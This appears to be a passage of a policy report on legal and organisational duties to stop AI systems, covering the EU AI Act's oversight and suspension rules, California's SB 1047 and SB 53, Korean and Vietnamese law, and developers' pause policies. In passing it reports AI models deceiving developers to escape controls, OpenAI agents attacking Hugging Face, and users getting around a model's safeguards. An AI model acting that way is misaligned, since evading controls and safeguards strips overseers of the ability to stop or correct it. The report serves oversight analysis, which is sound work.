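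### Which systems need a button, and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. The second covers AI systems that are products such as lifts or medical devices, or safety components of such products, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. A provider can remove a system from the first group if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk and documents its reasoning.

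Paying household bills is not a listed use, so the owner whose agent paid an unknown roofer would have no right to expect a stop button under article 14, even after it applies. The software that scores her for a bank loan would need one. This is a serious gap, because agents that spend money and send messages for ordinary people are among the systems that most need a reliable stop.

Article 14 also does not apply to the general-purpose models on which many of these agents run. Providers of those models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, whose list of systemic risks includes humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. According to Perez, Article 14 and this code are the only parts of the EU's regime that treat the ability to stop a system as a property of its design.

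Article 14 was due to apply to the Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 and to the product group a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on July 27, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. According to its preamble, technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. The article will now first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it.

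Even then, many systems will be exempt, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. If one unit is on the market by then, every later unit of the same type and model is exempt too. A company that sells the first unit of a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling that design for years without a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

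The exemption may matter less for AI than it would for lifts, since providers update software often and a large enough update ends the exemption. But this also gives providers a reason to avoid large updates, including ones that would make the system safer. Under Vietnam's stricter transition, systems already running when its AI law took effect in March 2026 have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance.

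The amendment also narrowed the product group. A component that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as having a safety function, although it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including article 14, where other product laws give equal protection.

Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. This should do little harm, since machinery law has required emergency stops for decades and is in some ways more precise about them than the AI Act.

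### The unfinished technical standard

The Act's drafters expected engineers to supply the missing detail. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) explains the process, which starts with the Commission asking the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. If the Commission then approves the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the Act. Companies may instead interpret the law for themselves, but they lose that presumption.

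The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of the end of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. Human oversight was originally covered alongside logging and transparency in the first part of a broader standard, according to *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), a record kept by ISS, Serbia's standards body. It later became a separate third part. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on August 7, 2026 and took comments until October 7, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The drafters still have to address the comments, after which the national bodies vote and the Commission decides whether to cite the resulting standard. If the standard is late again, the Commission can issue its own specifications.

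The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, suggests that the drafters have noticed several of the problems with human overseers. It has headings on the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where nobody can technically intervene in real time. It divides oversight into reviewing results afterwards, responding to alerts and watching continuously. It also has a heading for "safe state transition", in a list of functions that includes disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

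That heading covers about a page of a document that, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector. A page that has to apply to border control, credit scoring and power grids can require that a safe state be defined but can hardly define one itself, so the provider will probably have to.

Pouget and colleagues also report criticism that experts in the process work unpaid and behind closed doors, which favours large technology companies that can afford to send staff. A provider would prefer a definition of a safe state that its product already meets, and the people the product is used on have few representatives present to object.

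### A hiring agent that goes wrong at four in the afternoon

Annex III lists hiring, so a hiring agent is a fairly good example of what article 14 leaves open. Suppose a company uses one to read applications, reject weak candidates by email and book interviews. At four in the afternoon, an overseer in the personnel department notices that the agent has rejected every applicant with a foreign degree. It has sent 300 rejections, another 80 are waiting in the mail system, 12 interviews are due the next day, and applications close at midnight.

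Only someone the company has assigned as an overseer may press the button, so a rejected applicant or an unassigned colleague may not. Perez points out that article 14 gives public authorities no power over the button either. A national regulator can order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but it cannot use the button that the Act requires the provider to build.

Restricting access is sensible for a shared system. But article 14 does not protect the overseer if her manager thinks she stopped the agent needlessly. The button is of little use to her if she expects a reprimand for pressing it, so she needs something like the protection the Whirlpool workers had.

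The Act also doesn't make clear how much evidence she needs to stop the system. Recital 73 refers to stopping a system that "does not perform as intended", and article 14 mentions anomalies and unexpected performance. The foreign-degree pattern might be an anomaly, or it might arise because the company asked for candidates with a domestic licence. A system can also work as its provider intended and still harm people. The Act separately obliges the deployer to suspend a system in some circumstances, but article 14 sets no threshold at which anyone must press the button.

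The article requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak safeguard. Experience did not fully protect radiologists from this bias in the mammography experiment, and a warning in a manual might not have helped much either.

The Act does not define the safe state in which the agent must halt. If the button stops only the model, the 80 waiting rejections still go out. If it shuts down everything, including the application form, people who planned to apply that evening miss the deadline. It would probably be best to hold the 80 emails, keep the form open, leave the interviews in place and preserve the records of what the agent did. For that, the provider would have to give the overseer a control that treats the mail queue, the form and the calendar differently. No button can recall the 300 rejections already sent, so the company would have to write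 to those applicants again.

It may also be unclear who has to build such a control. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, becomes the provider in place of the original developer. Perez warns that the duty can then pass to the party less able to stop the system. The original developer must cooperate and give reasonably expected technical access, but mainly to help the new provider show that the system complies with the Act. The 2026 amendment adds fines for breaching this duty. The fines should help a new provider get the information it needs to build a stop button, but the amendment does not require the original developer to help when somebody presses it.

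Finally, the manager could switch the agent back on at nine the next morning, before anyone has found the fault. Article 14 does not say who may restart a system or on what evidence. EU machinery law is stricter, because releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not trigger one. The standard could easily copy that rule, and a separate requirement to record the reason for restarting would help later investigators.

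### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered much larger systems, those that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, the developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. According to Perez, that meant stopping the training run, the model itself, and every derivative under the developer's control. A derivative is a copy or a modified version, such as one trained further for medical questions.

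This definition specifies what must stop more exactly than article 14 does. It covers a model that has no users yet, and a company could not satisfy it by shutting down its main model while leaving a modified version running. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, in some circumstances, to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using. That would have provided a second way to stop a model if its developer refused or could not act.

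However, the definition does not cover the program around an agent or the services it uses. Fully shutting down the model behind the hiring agent would have left the 80 rejections in the mail queue.

The developer also had to state in advance, in a written safety protocol, when it would carry out a full shutdown. This is better than leaving the conditions unspecified, because a company that has published its conditions finds it harder to explain why it ignored them. But the developer would still choose the conditions and judge whether they had been met.

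When designing the shutdown, the developer had to consider that it might disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company balanced its grid with a derivative running on the developer's servers, an instant shutdown could cause a blackout. The developer might warn the power company first, or keep that one service running until human operators had taken over. Perez found only one other proposal that takes into account the harm a stop could cause. The bill required the developer only to consider the risk, and did not specify the order in which to shut things down or how much disruption would justify delay.

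The hardest argument concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and its developer then discovers that the model helps people make a biological weapon. The developer can stop its own copy but not the others. A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would in practice forbid them from publishing the weights.

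Early drafts of SB 1047 did not make clear whether the shutdown requirement covered copies of a model outside the developer's control, which worried open-weight developers. Wiener amended the bill to limit the requirement to models that the developer controls. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li nonetheless argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might switch off. By then the amendment had largely resolved that concern for downloaded copies. The concern remained fair for customers whose products depended on a model running on the developer's servers, but they already face the risk that the developer will withdraw the model for commercial reasons.

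The amendment made the duty possible to obey by excluding the copies that are hardest to stop. Supporters could reply that the bill addressed those copies separately, by requiring developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor derivatives of them caused catastrophic harm. Developers would have had to consider misuse before publishing the weights, while they could still keep them private. That requirement offered real protection, but it still gave open-weight developers reason to fear liability for what strangers did with their work. No shutdown rule can resolve this, because the disagreement is about whether to publish the most capable models at all.

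Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law based only on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. He also argued that it would burden large models doing harmless work. These are reasonable criticisms of a threshold based on computing power, though they would also support a wider shutdown requirement.

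California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a shutdown requirement. According to Perez, developers must instead report certain critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. A federal kill-switch bill introduced in July 2026 would bring back the requirement for a shutdown capability.

### Korea and Vietnam require a response

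South Korea wrote an "emergency shutdown" into its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Article 60 has two parts that do not fit together well. The first lets the science minister publish minimum safety measures, including an emergency shutdown function, and recommend that companies adopt them. The second lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or service provider to activate the shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

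Korean law therefore recommends that companies build a shutdown function but requires them to respond to urgent requests. A company that ignored the recommendation could receive such a request and have no function to activate. It might even argue that this was good cause for not complying. It could perhaps cut the power or close its service, but nobody would have worked out beforehand whether that was safe.

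Article 60 has two advantages over article 14. It states a definite trigger, and it distinguishes shutting down the technology from ceasing to provide the service to outsiders, which may be all an emergency requires. But the trigger is too narrow to cover the roofer's instalments or the 300 rejected applicants, since nobody in either case is in physical danger.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to monitor and respond to safety accidents and to assign human overseers to high-impact systems. Perez notes that both duties presuppose an ability to stop the system, which the law does not require. The law mentions the older emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. Korea evidently still considers the engineering unfinished, more than five years after giving officials the power to request a shutdown.

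Vietnam's AI law concentrates on what happens after a serious incident. Under article 12, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies may also require a suspension, a recall or a reassessment. Perez calls this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national AI law the study examined.

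Article 12 assigns responsibilities more clearly than the EU's rule, but its duty begins only after something has gone wrong. A provider may also choose to fix the system without suspending it, which makes sense for a small fault but could be dangerous if the first fix fails. Careful companies will build a stop so that they can comply quickly, but a careless one may discover during the incident that it has none.

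| Rule | Must the capability exist beforehand? | What sets off a stop? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems, as appropriate and proportionate | The overseer's judgement | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | Yes, for the largest models | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Korea, article 60 | The minister may recommend it | An agency's request, to prevent imminent physical harm | In force |
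| Vietnam, article 12 | The law does not say so | A serious incident, or a state agency's demand when necessary after one | In force |

A rule that requires only a response can apply to any system, even one nobody foresaw, and it doesn't make companies spend money on controls they never use. But it depends on companies being able to improvise a safe halt during an emergency. Chemical plant operators don't rely on improvising, and a company running an agent with access to thousands of accounts shouldn't either.

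### Is it wise to require a stop in every product?

The main argument for a design requirement is that it works before anyone has been harmed and does not depend on victims to act. The applicants with foreign degrees may never learn that software rejected them. Few Europeans have used their right to have a say in automated decisions, but a stop button can also protect those who haven't, provided that the overseer presses it. The requirement also makes other rules easier to carry out, because a company that already has a tested way to stop its system can comply sooner with a regulator's order or a customer's request.

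A stop is also easier to test than most safety properties. An inspector could give the hiring agent fictitious applications, wait until it had queued a hundred emails, press the button at a random moment and count how many were sent afterwards. She could check whether the records were intact and whether an unauthorised person could restart the agent. She could then repeat the test with the model instructed to keep going. According to Perez, Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard already requires developers to state how long a rollback or a switched-off feature takes to reach every endpoint.

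Pouget and colleagues doubt that experts working on the AI standards will be able to set numerical limits like those for lead in food, because AI systems are too diverse. They are probably right about "acceptable risk", but anyone can count the seconds until the last outgoing message after a stop, and the number of actions left unfinished. Limits on these would have to differ between a hiring agent and a power grid, so they belong in standards for particular sectors.

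One objection is that such a law locks in one way of stopping a system, in which an employee beside a machine presses a button. Automatic limits would have helped Knight Capital more than a better button, and no single button can stop every part of an agent that runs on several companies' equipment.

The Act's words "or a similar procedure" allow other designs, and engineers can revise a standard without asking legislators to amend the Act. It is encouraging that the draft standard has a heading on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible. But more than three years passed between the Commission's request and a draft on human oversight for public comment, and in that time agents went from a curiosity to a mass-market product. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring results, such as an end to new payments within a set time, and letting the provider choose the mechanism.

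Companies may also comply only on paper. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor, and the assessor codes in the European Union's 2026 amendment reflect this. The provider of a hiring or credit system checks its own compliance. It could describe a button in the technical file and put one on the screen without ever finding out whether it stops the mail queue. Britain's railways are a discouraging precedent, since most companies went years without the approved passenger alarm that the law required.

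The objection is strong without drills, so the provider should have to demonstrate the stop, and the deployer should have to repeat the demonstration with its own staff and connections. The provider cannot do this alone because it does not know which mail system or calendar each customer will connect. Regular drills would cost money and interrupt work, so it would be reasonable to require them only for systems that can do damage quickly.

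Security is the other worry, since an attacker could use a stop control to halt the system. A rival could shut down a company's ordering agent on its busiest day, and a hostile government could do the same to software that runs a water supply. Triton, the malware found at the Saudi petrochemical plant, attacked a control of this kind. The danger grows with the number of customers one switch affects. A false command to one hiring agent would delay some interviews, while a false "full shutdown" under SB 1047 could have cut off every customer of a large model at once.

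Perez proposes verifying both who sends a stop command and whether that person has authority over that particular stop. This works, but it takes time and excludes bystanders, who may be the first to notice a problem. The provider can reduce these drawbacks by matching the check to the damage a false stop would do. Pausing one user's payments could take a single tap, while stopping a service that hospitals depend on could require two trained people. An attack achieves very little if it only pauses an agent and an operator can verify the command and resume work within minutes.

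## Stopping as a duty of the organisations that build and use AI, 2022 to 2026

A company can fail to stop an AI system that has a working stop button because nobody is responsible for pressing it. An organisational duty assigns that responsibility. The EU AI Act contains such a duty, but it will not apply before December 2027. In the United States and Britain, the duty comes mostly from voluntary standards and AI companies' own policies. A few American states have begun to require the largest developers to publish such policies and report serious incidents.

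### Who must suspend the system and whom they must tell

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, the organisation using a high-risk AI system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create a risk. The AI Act defines such a risk as one to health, safety or fundamental rights that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose.

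Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, the provider's duty instead begins when it has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act. The provider must then immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers, while recalling it takes it back from existing customers or disables it for them.

Suppose the hiring agent that rejected every applicant with a foreign degree were already subject to both articles. The overseer has pressed the button and told her manager what she saw. The next steps should be these:

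1. The hiring company considers whether the agent may be discriminating against applicants. If it has reason to think so, it must keep the agent suspended.
2. Without undue delay, it informs the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises AI products.
3. The provider investigates the cause with the company's help. If it has reason to consider that the agent breaches the Act, it corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it.
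4. The provider tells its distributors and, where applicable, the other companies that use the agent. It also reports the fault and any correction to the authority.

The fourth step is probably the most valuable, because another employer may be rejecting the same kinds of applicants without having noticed. But neither article requires anyone to tell the 300 people the agent has already rejected. They are entitled to know that the company used a high-risk system on them, but not that it later suspended the system because of a fault.

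After a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, the deployer must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. This part of article 26 does not mention suspension, although a deployer that has just had a serious incident will usually have reason to consider the system a risk.

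The deployer judges whether it has to suspend the system. This makes some sense, because it has the logs and can act within minutes, while an authority might need days to understand the situation. But the deployer also bears the cost of a stop, so it has a motive to find that nothing is wrong. The words "reason to consider" limit its discretion because they do not require proof, and a regulator could later find that the deployer had reason to suspend even if its managers sincerely disagreed. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

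The same evidence triggers both the suspension and the report to the authority. A manager who would otherwise pause the agent for an afternoon may hesitate if pausing it means telling a regulator that the company may have broken discrimination law. Companies don't have to report pauses made for lesser reasons, so they have an incentive to record pauses as routine maintenance. Regulators could reduce that incentive by treating prompt reports leniently.

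Under Article 26, a bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend probably still applies. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data when they report a problem. The article lets an outside body decide on a stop in only one case, when police use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect. They must usually request authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours, and if it refuses, they must stop that use immediately and delete the data.

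According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties start on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the stop-button requirement. Neither article will cover the household payment agent, and the stop-button requirement will not cover it either.

### Standards that companies may choose to follow

The nearest American equivalent is MANAGE 2.4, an item in a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It asks organisations to have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. Perez cites it among provisions that leave open who may stop a system and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The condition for stopping a system is also too narrow, because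 an AI debt-collection agent that hounds vulnerable people may be doing exactly what its owner intended.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's overall management of AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, monitor its systems, give staff a way to report concerns and correct any failure to comply. Outside bodies can certify that the organisation does so. But none of the standard's 38 listed controls deals specifically with shutting a system down, so a customer cannot learn from a certificate how long it would take to stop a particular agent.

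In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to decide, before deploying an AI agent, who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On August 20 it added interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace.

According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the August advice is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" when someone detects or reports an incident. This covers warnings from outside as well as the organisation's own alarms. Organisations may want to run agents only in office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. An agent's instructions should specify when it must stop and ask for approval. But the organisation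 should not rely on instructions alone, and may need to repeat the important ones, because an agent can lose them when it compresses its record of a long task.

The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace. Such information could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it had to stop an attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were.

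The most prominent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor a company's models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The internal team and the committee must make sure that the company fixes any problems, but none of the layers specifies when the company must halt a model.

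According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the results may be hard to compare.

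President Trump called the accord morally binding and described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, was more demanding. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he said in October the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. The task force is still considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently.

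### What AI developers have promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

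Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, commits the company to a delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

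Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In a securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything, because it would still need clear evidence about its competitors, which it will seldom have while they keep their strongest models secret.

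Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it also remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do the same, so the clarification gives outsiders no extra assurance.

The person who led the rewriting of the policy defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the grounds that Anthropic could always revise its commitments. The post concedes that people easily got the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The admission is candid, but it suggests that the original promise was never much of a guarantee, since a company that can rewrite its own conditions for pausing can remove them just before they would apply.

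The other large developers have similar policies.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company should do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | A highly capable model, with evidence about competitors | Delay development and deployment | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model at the "Critical" level of capability | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
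| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A model at a critical capability level | Withhold release until it has made an adequate case for safety | An internal governance body |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule | A severe alert that responders cannot show to be false within 30 minutes | Pause the activity | The responders |

The first three rules are mainly about whether to build or release a model. Their developers wrote much less about taking down a model already in use. That is a different job because customers may depend on the model by then, and the evidence may come from an unexpected alert instead of a planned evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring rule fits that situation better because an alert triggers it and responders have a deadline.

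These policies can still affect what companies do. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold contributed to its partial pause of Astra in August 2026. But this is one case of a company applying its own rule, and it does not show what OpenAI would do if a pause meant losing a major product.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 covers more ordinary products. It requires teams to state how quickly a rollback takes effect and to identify who will oversee and control the system after release. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, sets rules for the models themselves. They must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Since training cannot guarantee that a model obeys, the 2022 requirement to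 identify human overseers is probably more dependable than the draft's rules for models.

### Who can say no

In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Adobe's head of AI and data governance argues that the hard part is deciding who has the authority to stop a model. Companies have bought dashboards and registries and appointed ethics officers and governance councils. These officers and councils can raise concerns, but the decision to stop one usually belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets.

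Adobe gave every AI system a named owner and set up a central steering committee that reports to its trust and security organisation, so the person who can refuse to let a system go ahead does not report to anyone who benefits from it.

The argument about incentives is persuasive, although its author runs the arrangement and gives no figures on how often the committee has stopped anything. Independence also has drawbacks. People outside the product team will usually hear of a fault later and understand it less well, and they may stop systems too often because they don't answer for lost sales. One solution is to let the people closest to the system stop it immediately but require the independent group to approve a restart. Nobody then has to wait for a committee meeting in an emergency, and a product manager cannot restart the system alone.

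Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. According to The Next Web, he said an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. The comparison is useful because companies already know how to suspend an employee's access during an investigation without implying guilt. Managers might pause an agent more readily if they saw it the same way. The comparison fits less well when a company has to stop a thousand identical agents at once and has nobody trained to take over their work.

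That last problem is central to Duffus and May's *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (2026). They argue that a kill switch is of no practical use if managers will not disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it. A bank therefore needs a tested fallback, such as processing cases by hand or applying simple fixed rules. It also needs a named owner, because committees tend to stall when speed matters most.

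Duffus and May, who work for Wolters Kluwer, cite the company's survey of 230 US banking professionals. About 72 percent named either protocols for shutting off models or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. This suggests that many banks have not settled these matters, though it does not mean that 72 percent of banks lack a shutdown protocol. Wolters Kluwer also sells compliance products, so it benefits when banks worry about being unprepared. US banking regulators have not settled these matters either, since their revised April 2026 guidance on managing model risk is nonbinding and excludes generative and agentic AI.

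In *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) propose that organisations decide in advance where AI should withdraw and build that decision into the software. A system could give no answer when it is very uncertain or when a case is unlike anything in its training data. They observe that managers and employees may want more or less AI use than suits the organisation's owners, which is another reason to set the criteria beforehand. Automatic withdrawal would spare staff many small decisions, but it works only for problems the system can recognise, so it would miss errors made with high confidence.

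### A procedure for a bank

Suppose a bank uses a supplier's agent to write to customers who have fallen behind on their loans and to agree payment plans with them. One Saturday, several customers complain that the agent has demanded money they have already paid. A workable procedure might run as follows:

1. Before launch, the bank names an owner for the agent and a person on duty for every shift, including weekends. It writes down some triggers, such as ten similar complaints in a day.
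2. Any employee may report a problem, and the person on duty can pause the agent without asking a manager.
3. A conventional program holds the agent's unsent messages and preserves its records. Staff handle urgent cases by phone, and the bank suspends late fees so that nobody pays more because the agent has stopped replying.
4. The owner tells the supplier, the customers who received wrong demands and, where the law requires it, the regulator.
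5. Someone outside the collections team approves the restart after seeing the cause, the correction and a test on old cases. The agent then returns to a small share of customers before it resumes all its work.

Gulf News advises businesses to agree beforehand who can approve a restart, since restarting before anyone has checked unfinished transactions may let the problem continue. Perez notes that Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in stages, after training a filter against the method people had used to get around the model's safeguards. Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of structured reopening.

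The bank also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before someone pauses the agent. Suppose a pause of a few hours costs $5,000 in staff time and late payments, while leaving a real fault running until Monday costs $200,000. If a pause would prevent that whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5 percent. At that threshold, 39 of every 40 pauses would be false alarms, so an employee following a sensible policy would look foolish after most pauses.

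Protection from reprisal therefore has to cover honest mistakes. Many industrial companies' stop-work policies already let employees halt a job, and a bank could do the same for software. Its managers should also review decisions to let the agent continue, not just decisions to pause it. A good fallback makes a pause easier to justify. If it cut the cost of a pause from $5,000 to $1,000, the bank should be willing to pause when the chance of a real fault is as low as 0.5 percent.

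The person on duty also needs working access to the controls, clear information about what the agent is doing and enough time to review it. If the bank doesn't provide these, the person's main role is to take the blame when something goes wrong.

The bank should run unannounced drills of the whole procedure, sometimes at a weekend, and measure the time from the first report to the agent's last message. The drills would also show whether the fallback can handle a full day's work and whether the person on duty knows that pausing the agent is part of the job.

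### Competition and dependence on suppliers

Commercial pressure is a serious objection to leaving the decision with the company, and Anthropic's abandoned pledge is the clearest evidence for it. Anthropic's defence is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable argument about pausing the development of new models, perhaps for months, but it does not apply to pausing a faulty collections agent for an afternoon, which would hardly affect the bank's competitive position. Voluntary rules are therefore more credible for short operational stops than for long pauses in development.

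A bank may want to stop an AI system but be unable to do so without its supplier. Duffus and May point out that the supplier often has the power to take a system offline, while the bank has to answer to regulators. A named owner inside the bank has no real authority unless the contract provides it, and older software agreements typically don't. They recommend contracts that require the supplier to report incidents promptly, give notice of changes to the model, provide access to information about the model and its data, and warn the bank about complaints that suggest a fault in the AI.

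Even without the supplier's help, the bank can usually revoke the agent's access to the bank's customer records and email, and it should confirm this before signing the contract. A small firm that buys a standard product may be unable to negotiate any terms, so a legal duty on the provider is more useful to it than advice about contracts.

### Checking what companies say about themselves

Outsiders also have trouble verifying that a developer follows its own policy. Anthropic has reported that in its first year under its policy, it finished one set of evaluations three days late and left some basic testing techniques out of others. Reporting these lapses is to its credit, but companies find it easier to admit small failures than large ones.

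External audits could provide better evidence if the auditors are independent. Anthropic has fairly strict rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, should not depend entirely on work from AI companies, and remains free to publish criticism. Companies hiring auditors under the White House Accord could usefully adopt the same conditions. However, Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that outsiders cannot judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, requests one. A review requested by the trust may be private. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment, by which time the company may have gone ahead. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but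 does not assess whether its decisions were good.

American states have started to make some of these practices compulsory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. This gives a company's published promises some legal force, though the company still writes them and can change them. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not automatically become enforceable.

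New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

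An incident report cannot stop the incident it describes, but it may lead another company to stop a similar system. Reports also let a regulator compare what happened with the company's published triggers. If a developer promised to pause after a certain kind of alert and did not, its own report could be evidence against it. These laws have the same weakness as article 26, because the company initially decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

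Whistleblowers can partly make up for this. California protects certain employees of frontier developers who disclose serious dangers, and the EU AI Act extends the EU's general protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Sharing the reports may matter most, because employees can't flag a misleading public statement if they have never seen the unredacted report.

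These protections mainly cover people who disclose a problem. An engineer who pauses a valuable system on her own judgement and turns out to be mistaken may have little protection, because she has disclosed nothing. The state laws on frontier developers also do not cover most organisations that only use AI, such as the bank with the collections agent. For those organisations, American law relies largely on industry regulators and on the terms each customer can get from its supplier.

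Auditors will learn little about how an organisation stops its AI systems if they only read policies. An auditor could arrive unannounced in the evening, ask the person on duty to pause a test copy of an agent, and see how long it takes and whether anyone has to call a manager for permission. She could also ask for the records of the last twenty severe alerts, including those when staff let the system continue, and, without managers in the room, interview the employees who made those decisions.

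## Government orders and kill-switch bills in 2026

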